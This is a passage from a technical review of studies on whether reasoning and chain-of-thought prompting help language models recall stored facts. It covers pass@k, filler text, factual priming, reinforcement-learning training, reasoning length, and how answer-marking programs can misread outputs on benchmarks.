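A *hybrid model* has trained reasoning that users can switch on or off. This allows a cleaner comparison because the stored facts stay the same. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three hybrid models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

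Their main measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers to a question is correct. They sampled 100 answers per question to estimate it. Suppose 5 of the 100 are correct and *k* is 10. If we draw ten answers without replacement, the chance that the first is wrong is 95/100, the chance that the second is also wrong is 94/99, and so on down to 86/91 for the tenth. The product, 0.584, is the chance that all ten are wrong, so pass@10 is about 42%. For the same question, pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) is 5%.

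Comparing pass@1 with pass@100 separates two ways reasoning might help. If reasoning raises the number of correct answers from 5 to 30 in 100, pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, but pass@100 was already 100% and can't improve. If it raises the number from 0 to 3, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@100 goes from 0 to 100%. The second case is more interesting for recall because the model can now reach an answer it never produced before.

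Reasoning improved pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The improvement was often larger at high *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the score nearly doubled at some values of *k*. Weaker models gained more relative to their scores without reasoning.

The gains don't seem to come from breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the multi-step questions didn't benefit more from reasoning. But there were too few of these to rule out a difference, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro it was unclear whether reasoning helped with them.

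High values of *k* do reward guessing. If a question asks for a year, a model that spreads 100 answers over several decades may well hit the right one. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing relations with many possible answers, but SimpleQA-Verified does include questions about years. Single-attempt accuracy is less vulnerable, and it also rose. Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. (The figures with reasoning leave out 25 and 39 questions respectively.)

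Switching reasoning off may not remove all of it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that, with reasoning switched off, six models wrote out reasoning before the answer more often as questions became more open-ended. Any leftover reasoning would make the measured benefit of reasoning too small.

### Filler text can help too

Gekhman and colleagues then examined what the reasoning text contributes. In their first experiment, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

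One possible reason is that the model simply works better in its reasoning mode, whatever the text. But when the same test was run with the sentence written only once, the model did worse than with the long version, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined.

One of their example questions is what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning, but correctly answered 2018 with reasoning, even though it only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the single sentence.

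This differs from the early result that a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's performance on word problems. Filler can't carry an intermediate result forward, so it helps little with serial calculation, but it does give the model more computation to retrieve a fact. LaMDA's training may also matter, since it did not teach the model to use text written before an answer.

The filler results also suggest that the content of the reasoning matters less on a single attempt, which is what an exam usually measures. On one attempt, filler came within about two points of real reasoning on both sets of questions. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recalled facts, and real reasoning did stay well ahead of filler at high *k*.

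### Feeding recalled facts back to the model

The second experiment tested the content of the reasoning. When a model reasons about a factual question, it tends to list candidate answers and related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer, an effect they call *factual priming*. They used another model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning, then removed any that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the model's own answer. Then they gave the remaining facts to Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning switched off.

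The list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and worked much better than an equally long text that repeated "There is no factual information in the context." With reasoning switched on, inserting the list in place of the model's reasoning matched the performance of full reasoning on EntityQuestions at a fraction of the length.

The list might help by giving the answer away. The first filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without tying it to the question, so a correct name could still appear among the candidates. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank but remained considerable, so leaked answers can explain only part of it.

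One question was to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. Its reasoning listed ten kings, and the filter removed the line that identified the tenth. Given the remaining lines, the model correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. This recall question is slightly unusual because the earlier kings in a numbered list lead fairly directly to the next one, whereas knowing who else signed to a record label would presumably help less.

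The encoding test that Calderon and colleagues used also puts related text before a question, and the model then produces a fact that it couldn't produce from the question alone. Their text comes from Wikipedia, while a reasoning model has to write its own and may get it wrong.

### What happens when the intermediate facts are false

Gekhman and colleagues checked how often the reasoning contained false facts by having Gemini-2.5-Flash look up every extracted fact with web search. They sorted the pieces of reasoning into those with only correct facts and those with at least one false fact, and left out any they couldn't classify.

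| Questions | Correct final answers, all facts true | Correct final answers, at least one false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm that a false fact does. A model can recall less about an obscure author than a famous one, so it will make more mistakes in both its written steps and its final answer. The checking prompt adds to this problem by instructing the model to mark a fact as incorrect if it finds no evidence for it, which is more likely with obscure subjects.

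To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They took questions with at least ten pieces of reasoning that contained a false fact and at least ten that contained only true ones, then plotted accuracy after the first kind against accuracy after the second. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If those lines pass through zero, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time after only true facts would do so 42% or 43% of the time after a false one, a much smaller drop than the raw gaps suggest.

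Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Some of the points are based on as few as ten answers, and the resulting random error in the horizontal measurement would by itself pull the slope below 1. The comparison is also still a correlation, because an attempt that starts badly may produce both a false fact and a wrong answer. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical reasoning would test directly whether one causes the other.

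Checking the facts helped to select better answers. Choosing at random among all the attempts gave 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified. Choosing only among attempts that mentioned facts gave 30.2%, and requiring all of those facts to be correct gave 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%.

### Training a model to recall

If reasoning can help a model recall stored facts, training might make it more effective. Developers have mostly trained reasoning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether models trained this way could still get better at reasoning to recall *parametric knowledge*, the facts stored in their weights.

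Three reasoning models scored higher on factual questions with their usual reasoning than when forced to leave it blank. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% on TriviaQA with blank reasoning and 60.1% with its usual reasoning, and Olmo-3-7B-Think rose from 41.4% to 55.1%. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than a point. The average difference across TriviaQA and Natural Questions was 6.9 points. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points more across four models.

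Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA questions regardless of the reasoning. The table shows how often the model's answers to questions outside the training set contained the correct answer.

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
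| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The 9.9-point gain on TriviaQA is large, but it carried over only partly to other questions, and the change on SimpleQA wasn't statistically significant. The score on a stricter measure, which requires an exact match, rose by 27.1 points on TriviaQA. Much of that increase presumably came from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

Training did not visibly improve the model's reasoning. Its average reasoning on TriviaQA grew from 94 tokens to 107, and in many of the newly correct cases the right answer just appeared earlier. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model brought up Rabindranath Tagore and ended with "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model produced "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. Ma and Hewitt comment that the right reasoning for recall may be whatever text brings out the memory, whether or not it makes sense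 to a reader.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to rule out that training simply adds facts. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions about rare facts that it couldn't answer, then tested it on a separate set that it also couldn't answer, about facts that had probably appeared often in its earlier training data. The two sets involved different kinds of relation, so learning the facts in one gave no direct help with the other. Accuracy on the second set rose from 0 to 10.1% after reinforcement learning, but only to 0.96% after ordinary training on the correct answers.

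The experiment tested the model on facts chosen because it had missed them in three attempts, so a few correct answers would have appeared by luck anyway. The 0.96% suggests that luck contributed little. Most of the gain depended on repeatedly training the model on its own fresh attempts. The result supports the idea that training can improve access to stored facts, although 90% of them remained inaccessible.

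### More reasoning brings little further benefit

The main experiments by Zhao and colleagues compare short reasoning with long reasoning, while the studies above compare reasoning with none. Their findings therefore don't necessarily contradict those studies, even though the title of their paper says that extra computation isn't yet effective for questions that depend on knowledge.

In tests of 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting without getting noticeably more questions right. Several models also made up more answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 tokens to 3,300.

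Most of the new errors, including 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's on SimpleQA, came from questions that the models had previously declined to answer. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without finding any real evidence, and its answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a kind of confirmation bias, in which the model makes up details that support its first guess.

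An appendix to the same paper does compare reasoning with none. On SimpleQA, with "off" meaning little or no reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
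| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

The models did not answer every question. Four of the six got more questions right with reasoning, but not all for the same reason. When GPT-5 gave an answer, it was right 45% of the time without reasoning and 74% with it, which looks like better recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from about 30% to 32%, so nearly all of its gain came from attempting more questions.

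That distinction matters less on a multiple-choice exam, where models normally have to pick an option. On open questions, some of the reported recall gains may come from models answering more often. Calderon and colleagues exclude unanswered attempts from their grades and still find large gains, so more frequent answering can't be the whole explanation.

The two Qwen models didn't improve on SimpleQA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models lack the facts, which fits their low scores and the dependence on encoding. These studies suggest that a moderate amount of reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, and that further reasoning mostly produces more confident guesses.

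### Why didn't the Hong Kong humanities scores rise?

Calderon and colleagues found that prompting GPT-4.1 to write out steps was enough for it to recall some facts it had missed when answering directly. Yet zero-shot CoT lowered the average humanities score on the Hong Kong benchmark by five points. Three explanations for why scores didn't improve are plausible. The models may never have encoded the local facts, the multiple-choice options may already help recall as steps do on open questions, or prompted steps may not help recall the way trained reasoning does.

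Zhang and colleagues provide evidence on the last two. They compared eight ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts on three recall tests. PopQA has open questions about people, places and works. The other two are multiple-choice tests on the meanings of patent codes and medical codes. They used direct prompts, CoT prompts, and prompts to go through related facts or neighbouring codes before answering. The table gives averages over the eight pairs, with each model's answer decided by majority vote over three runs.

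| Test | Ordinary model, direct | Ordinary model, CoT | Ordinary model, guided recall | Reasoning model, direct prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA, open | 37.4% | 42.8% | 47.1% | 44.1% |
| Patent codes, multiple choice | 39.5% | 43.3% | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| Medical codes, multiple choice | 50.2% | 54.5% | 64.0% | 66.7% |

#### Facts that the models never encoded

Writing out steps would help less with facts that a model has not encoded. Gemma 3 4B failed to encode 57% of the Wikipedia facts, and Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23%. Many of the models in the Hong Kong study were similar in size, and some of its questions about local celebrities and party politics are probably more obscure than the average Wikipedia fact.

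Nobody has published an encoding test for the Hong Kong questions, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is probably smaller for the best models. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 got 75.1% of the Hong Kong-specific questions right. Allowing for lucky guesses among four options, this suggests it recognised about two-thirds of the answers, although it may have reached some of those by elimination. In any case, missing facts can't explain why scores fell.

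#### Options that already prompt the memory

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that almost all of their models did worse on reverse questions than on others when they had to produce the answer. When given four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. These models weren't writing out steps, so the options alone were enough to overcome the difficulty.

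That would leave less for a chain of thought to recover. Suppose writing out steps would help a model recall ten more facts on an exam with open questions. If the same questions had four options each, and the model recognised seven of the answers and guessed the other three, it would get 7.75 right on average without any steps. Writing out steps could then add only 2.25 correct answers on average, instead of ten.

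However, multiple choice doesn't eliminate the gain. CoT prompting raised the average score by about four points on each of the two code tests, and guided recall raised it by 11 and 14 points. Writing out steps may be especially helpful for codes because a model can use their numbering to narrow down the answer, which it can't do for a question about a Hong Kong singer. To identify procedure 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter, it can start from the chapter and narrow down to the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99. The patent test also has only 94 questions, so its four-point gain is fewer than four extra correct answers per model.

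The evidence lacks a test of the same ordinary facts in open-ended and multiple-choice formats, each with and without steps. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), Calderon and colleagues compared the two formats, but only without steps. They asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 papers, then had it pick the answer from four options, and corrected for guessing. Their results therefore can't show how much steps add once the options are visible.

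#### Prompted steps and trained reasoning

The third explanation has the most direct evidence, but the evidence conflicts. In the Wikipedia study, trained models recovered more than prompted ones, and their answers became more consistent. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Storage to Access*. CoT prompting changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 51.6% to 51.2%, while switching on trained reasoning raised the newer Qwen3-8B's from 50.9% to 60.1%. Results on Natural Questions and PopQA showed the same pattern. However, both models also received a few retrieved facts that left out the answer, so the test didn't measure memory alone. The two models also differ in more than their training to reason.

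CoT prompting improved PopQA scores for all eight ordinary models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The average gain was 5.5 points, most of the reasoning models' 6.7-point advantage. On medical codes, the reasoning models' advantage was much larger, and the gain from CoT was only about a quarter of it. Writing out steps can therefore help an ordinary model recall more, but how much more depends heavily on the questions.

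Whether writing out steps helps recall also depends on what the prompt asks for. Guided recall beat plain CoT prompting on all three tests. Ying and colleagues also tried RECITE, which has the model first recite relevant information from memory. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4% on TriviaQA with RECITE, almost six points above its direct score, although the plain step-by-step prompt had not improved its score. The Hong Kong prompts asked for analysis rather than related facts.

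DeepSeek-V3 provides the most informative comparison because both the Hong Kong study and the one by Zhang and colleagues tested it, though perhaps in different releases. With CoT prompting, its score rose 7.5 points on PopQA and 9.1 on the multiple-choice medical codes, but fell 3.1 on the Hong Kong humanities questions. Neither a lack of trained reasoning nor the multiple-choice format alone can explain that difference. Other possible explanations include the facts tested, the wording and language of the prompts, and the way each study extracted the answers.

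## Why does step-by-step prompting sometimes lower the score?

Step-by-step prompting can lower the score because the model chooses the wrong option more often, or because the marking program misses some of its answers even though it chooses just as well. A table of accuracies can't separate the two. Cases where the model does choose worse are well documented, though mostly on tasks unlike exam questions. The largest fall in the Hong Kong study was probably due to the marking program missing answers.

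### Tasks where putting thoughts into words hurts people

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they have to verbalise their thinking. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used this literature to look for tasks where CoT would hurt models. It adapted one experiment for each of six kinds of task and found large drops in performance in three.

One of the three is learning an artificial grammar. A hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 of them and must judge whether a new string follows the same rules. The invalid strings have a single letter changed. GPT-4o got 87.5% of 4,400 problems right when it answered directly and 64.4% with CoT (guessing gives 50%). Six of the seven other models also did worse with CoT, by 1.8 to 8.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

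The paper's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On 440 of the grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answering, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as the baseline. Some of the gap could come from other differences between the models. Those differences probably account for only a small part of it, because GPT-4o seems to have scored only 62.5% on the same problems with CoT.

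The second large drop was in face recognition. The model sees a face and must find the same person among five new images of people who all match the same description of age group, hair, eye colour and so on. All six models did worse with CoT, by 2.0 to 14.4 points, though the smallest drop wasn't significant. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Describing the face in words is of little help, because any description at that level of detail fits all five people.

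The remaining drop came from a task with exceptions to a rule. The model has to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicts the label for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also has its own licence plate, so the model can find the right label by looking up the plate in the earlier feedback. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get every label right when it answered directly, and 12.5 with CoT.

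This last result is the best evidence in the paper that the losses are real. With CoT, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight correct labels out of ten, which is what a model would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. A marking fault would be unlikely to produce a plateau at that number. A strongly worded prompt that told the model to match licence plates brought CoT up to the level of direct answering. The model could evidently write steps and still get a perfect score, but without that prompt it used the steps to look for a rule.

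The parallel with people failed on the other three tasks.

| Task | Effect of CoT on models | Explanation from Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether two statements contradict each other | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 4 to 8 points on the two larger datasets | The human participants had no training in logic, while models have seen a lot of it |
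| Choose a water level so that two cups spill at the same tilt | Changes from −8 to +2 points on 100 questions, none significant | People can imagine tilting the cups, and models lack that intuition |
| Choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points. GPT-4o changed by −2 to +7 | People saw each statement for four seconds, while models can go back to the whole list |

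These explanations are sensible, but Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever made them hard for people.

To check whether psychology had helped them find failures, the researchers compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons collected by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier comparisons had as large an average drop. This test treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks. The method was right about three of the six, so it is useful for finding failures but doesn't reliably predict what will happen on a particular task.

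None of the six tasks resembles a history exam. The vehicle task is probably the closest, because many recall items are arbitrary in the way licence plates are. On the question about CLP's first power plant, a model that looks for the most suitable-sounding address may reject Hung Hom, even if it would have chosen that answer immediately without step-by-step reasoning. This is only a guess about the cause of the humanities losses, since the experiment didn't include such questions.

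### Giving up a correct answer

Some models reach the right answer and then abandon it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined cases where R1-32B, an open reasoning model, solved a competition mathematics problem with a smaller token limit but failed with a larger one. In 54 of 80 randomly chosen cases (67.5%), the model explicitly abandoned its correct answer. In one counting problem, it correctly found 220 within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000, it rechecked its work, flagged a possible overcount, and changed the answer to 198. In 16 of the other cases, the model strayed into other approaches, and in 10 its output degraded.

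The sample contains only answers that went from right to wrong, so we can't use it to determine how often this happens or whether reconsidering corrected more answers than it made wrong.

Models often change their answer temporarily while reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) made models commit to an answer at successive points in their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back about three times per chain. These changes don't lower the score if the model finishes reasoning. But if an output limit interrupts the reasoning during one of them and the evaluator then asks for an answer, the model may give a wrong answer that it would have corrected.

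Whether extended thinking helps seems to depend on how good the model's first answer was. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, found that it helped with questions about what people mean in a social setting, where the literal reading misleads. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, which the paper explains by noting that the first intuition was sometimes right. The first answer is also right on many recall questions, if the model has learned the fact.

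*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what people in a story believe or want. The models failed more often when they reasoned for longer, and capping the number of thinking tokens helped. They also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification for each one. Having them reason first and then match their conclusion to an option countered this.

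Working backwards from the options could plausibly also lower a model's score on multiple-choice exams. The solved example about the Letters Patent in the Hong Kong prompts uses almost exactly this approach.

### Long reasoning or hard questions?

Cao and colleagues also found that models using one-shot CoT tended to do worse when they wrote more than 400 tokens. They concluded that longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model that lacks the knowledge. However, models may simply write more when a question is hard.

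In this invented exam, the length of the model's chain of thought has no effect on its accuracy. The model answers 80% of the 800 easy questions correctly and 40% of the 200 hard ones. It usually writes a short chain for easy questions and a long one for hard questions.

| Questions | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (80% right) | 720 | 80 |
| Hard (40% right) | 40 | 160 |
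| All | 592 of 760 right (78%) | 128 of 240 right (53%) |

Long answers score 25 points lower than shorter ones, but cutting them short would not raise their scores. Long chains are also more likely to hit an output limit before reaching an answer, which would lower their scores further even if the reasoning contained no errors.

The same problem affects an earlier finding, cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), that wrong answers on hard benchmarks used 225% more tokens than right ones. A better test keeps the question the same and either varies the reasoning budget or compares several attempts. *When More Thinking Hurts* and the theory-of-mind study both varied the budget, and both found some harm from long reasoning. But no single budget suits every question. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, *When More Thinking Hurts* found that the best budget varied by a factor of 7.5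 between difficulty levels.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual relationship between chain length and accuracy as an inverted U, with accuracy rising and then falling as the chain gets longer. One simple explanation for the fall is that errors build up. If each step is right 98% of the time and no later step repairs a mistake, a chain of five steps is right 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and a chain of 40 steps 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). That risk is worth taking when the question needs the steps, but not when they only add commentary on a fact the model already had.

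*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that research by Wu and others in 2026 supports the idea that errors build up over the steps, and that it found the best length of reasoning to be shorter for more capable models. The paper itself attributes the errors to the limited capacity of attention instead. Both explanations predict that accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer, so that pattern alone doesn't show which is right.

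### Small models

A model that makes more mistakes per step should lose more from writing steps. If each step is right 90% of the time, a five-step chain is right only 59% of the time. The four Qwen2.5 models in the Hong Kong study roughly fit this, assuming smaller models make more mistakes per step. Zero-shot CoT lowered the overall score by 8.2 points for the 3B model, 4.1 for the 7B, 1.1 for the 14B and 2.2 for the 72B. Gemma-2 lost 5.4 points at 2B and 1.6 at 27B. The Yi-1.5 models don't fit, since the 34B version lost 4.4 points and the 9B version lost 2.8.

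Poor reasoning is one plausible explanation. The Google researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting found that small models often wrote fluent nonsense. Small models are also worse at following format instructions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on 15 benchmarks and found that larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, so some of what looks like bad reasoning in a small model may be a good answer in the wrong format.

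### Answers that the marking program misses

The same study measured how much the marking itself can lower the score. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, then marked the outputs with both the usual text-matching program and a language model that compared each output with the correct answer. The language model's marks matched those of human markers 97.5% of the time.

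On multiple-choice questions, the matching program understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points. Only half a point of this came from outputs where the program found no answer. The rest came from outputs where it found text after "Final answer:" but failed to match it to the correct option. The program understated Llama-3 8B's accuracy by 23.3 points for much the same reason, but it did not understate Gemma-3 27B's.

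Answers can therefore be marked incorrectly even when few are unreadable, and testing a program on one kind of question doesn't show how well it will work on others. Llama-3 70B lost only 1.1 points on multiple choice, but on open mathematics questions it used the wrong format more than 60% of the time and lost 30.4 points.

### The collapse of Llama-3.1-70B

Most programs mark an answer as wrong if they can't find a chosen option in it. In that case:

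measured accuracy ≈ share of answers the program can read × accuracy on those answers

Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.7% on the Hong Kong benchmark with direct answering, 49.8% with zero-shot CoT and 39.6% with one-shot CoT. Suppose the model chose equally well each time and only the readability of its answers changed. To account for the whole fall, the program would have to miss 15% of the answers with zero-shot CoT (49.8 / 58.7 = 0.85) and about a third with one-shot CoT (39.6 / 58.7 = 0.67).

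The scores in each category are consistent with this.

| Category | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | Share of direct score kept | One-shot CoT | Share of direct score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEM | 60.5% | 51.9% | 86% | 43.2% | 71% |
| Social sciences | 59.5% | 50.7% | 85% | 41.4% | 70% |
| Humanities | 58.8% | 49.5% | 84% | 36.9% | 63% |
| Other | 55.9% | 47.4% | 85% | 38.3% | 69% |

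With zero-shot CoT, the model kept almost the same share of its score in every category. A formatting fault could easily cause this, because it need not depend on the subject. Bad reasoning is an unlikely explanation for similar losses in mathematics and local film trivia, especially since Sprague and colleagues found that CoT raised the same model's score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro by 23.8 points.

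The score also fell only when the model had to write steps. With one to five plain examples, it scored 58.1% every time. The older Llama-3-70B, which is the same size and from the same company, showed no similar fall. It scored 59.2% with direct answering, 58.2% with zero-shot CoT and 60.5% with one-shot CoT.

Llama-3.1-70B failed in the same way in another experiment, the apartment task. Liu and colleagues report that it often failed to return an answer after reasoning step by step. Its scores fell from 42% to 6%, 44% to 5% and 43% to 20% at the three levels of difficulty. Guessing among four apartments would give 25%, so scores of 5% and 6% are a sign of missing answers.

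This is still an inference. Cao and colleagues don't report the share of answers that their program failed to read, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* shows that a Llama model of this size can format multiple-choice answers almost perfectly under a different prompt. The one-shot losses also vary more across subjects than the zero-shot losses, and are largest in the humanities. If the fault removed 29% of the answers in every subject, as in STEM, the humanities score would be 42.0%. The actual score is five points lower, and that difference could be a real loss, similar to the losses in other models.

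The estimate of a third also depends on what the program does when it finds no clear answer. *ABCD* (2026) describes the standard marking code for MMLU-Pro, which first looks for the words "answer is" and a letter. If its earlier searches fail, it takes the last standalone letter from A to J. The first search succeeded on over 95% of outputs for most models, but on only about 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. Picking a stray letter makes unreadable answers score roughly like guesses, which get about 25% on a four-option exam instead of zero. Under such a rule, the program would have to misread 57% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to lower its score to 39.6%.

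Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Large had unusually large overall falls with one-shot CoT. Like Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Large held steady with plain examples and dropped in every category when the example included reasoning. Without these three models, the average STEM change from one-shot CoT would be +2.3 points instead of +0.3, and the average humanities change would be −3.7 instead of −5.5. Leaving out the worst results is bound to improve an average, so these aren't better estimates of the true effect. But the gap between STEM and the humanities stays at about six points, so it doesn't depend on these three models.

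Unreadable answers could also explain the general fall in the humanities, where the average score dropped from 59.3% to 54.3% with zero-shot CoT. To account for that drop, the program would have to miss about 8% more answers in the humanities and hardly any more in STEM. This is possible, because a model that doesn't know a local fact might say so, or name two options, more often than it would on a physics problem. Only reading the outputs would show whether this happened.

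### Claude's replies to five plain examples

Cao and colleagues did examine the outputs behind another sharp drop in score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.8% overall with three plain examples, 63.7% with four and 47.4% with five. Many of its replies to the five-example prompt were the same apology, "Sorry, I didn't understand your query," with a request for more details.

If Claude would otherwise have matched its three-example score of 66.8%, replies like these to 29% of the questions would be enough to explain the fall to 47.4% (47.4 / 66.8 = 0.71). With four examples, the problem had apparently already begun in STEM, where the score fell from 74.2% to 57.7%, although the humanities score rose.

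Cao and colleagues conclude that more examples may confuse a model. The replies show that something went wrong with long prompts for Claude, but they don't measure its knowledge of anatomy or Hong Kong politics. None of these prompts asked for written steps. Comparing one-shot CoT with five plain examples would have put CoT 19 points ahead (66.8% against 47.4%), a gap that had nothing to do with reasoning.

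### When steps make answers easier to read

Marking faults can also favour CoT. In *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave models 800 multiple-choice questions about the implied meaning of images such as cartoons, posters and paintings. Their program marked an answer as wrong if it couldn't extract an option. Zhang, Feng and colleagues say some scores rose with CoT because this happened less often for most models.

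Only two of the 18 models scored higher with CoT, GPT-4o by 0.8 points (about six answers) and Qwen2-VL-7B by 0.4 (about three). The other 16 scored lower, and GLM-4V fell the most, from 60.9% to 48.8%. If CoT made most models' answers easier to extract, the real loss was probably larger than the measured one.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that models whose scores fell often overinterpreted images they had understood correctly when answering directly. Similarly, in a sample of 100 of GPT-4o's mistakes with CoT, experts attributed 25% to reading too much into the image, with the model choosing an exaggerated, abstract option over a narrower correct one. CoT also sometimes led models to select several options, which created a new kind of unreadable answer, even though it generally made answers more readable. The experiment's single score therefore combines a real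 loss with both of these changes in readability.

### How to tell a real loss from a marking fault

An evaluator who has the outputs can separate these effects with a few checks, made for each prompt:

- Count the answers that the program can't read, by subject as well as overall. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports such rates for every model and test. Its program failed on 0.25% of final answers, but on 27% of the outputs in which models had to state their confidence from 0 to 100.
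- Count the outputs that stopped because they reached the length limit. If cut-offs caused the drop, raising the limit and rerunning those questions should restore the score.
- Read a sample of the answers that the program marked as wrong, including those from which it extracted a letter. A second model can help with the unreadable ones. *Promptception* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to look for a choice wherever text matching had failed.
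- Count how many answers went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from either to unreadable.

The last check is the most informative. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under both prompts, with these results:

| Direct answer | Right with CoT | Wrong with CoT | Unreadable with CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right (590) | 440 | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong (410) | 70 | 280 | 60 |

With CoT, the score falls from 59.0% to 51.0%. The whole drop comes from 90 correct answers that became unreadable to the program. Where the program could read both answers, the model did slightly better with CoT, which turned 70 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong.

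*Prefix Consistency* warns that leaving out the unreadable answers can mislead too, because a program may fail to read answers more often on hard questions. The direct answers provide a partial check. Without steps, the model correctly answered 60% of the questions whose step-by-step answers were unreadable, close to its 59% overall, so these questions don't seem to be especially hard.

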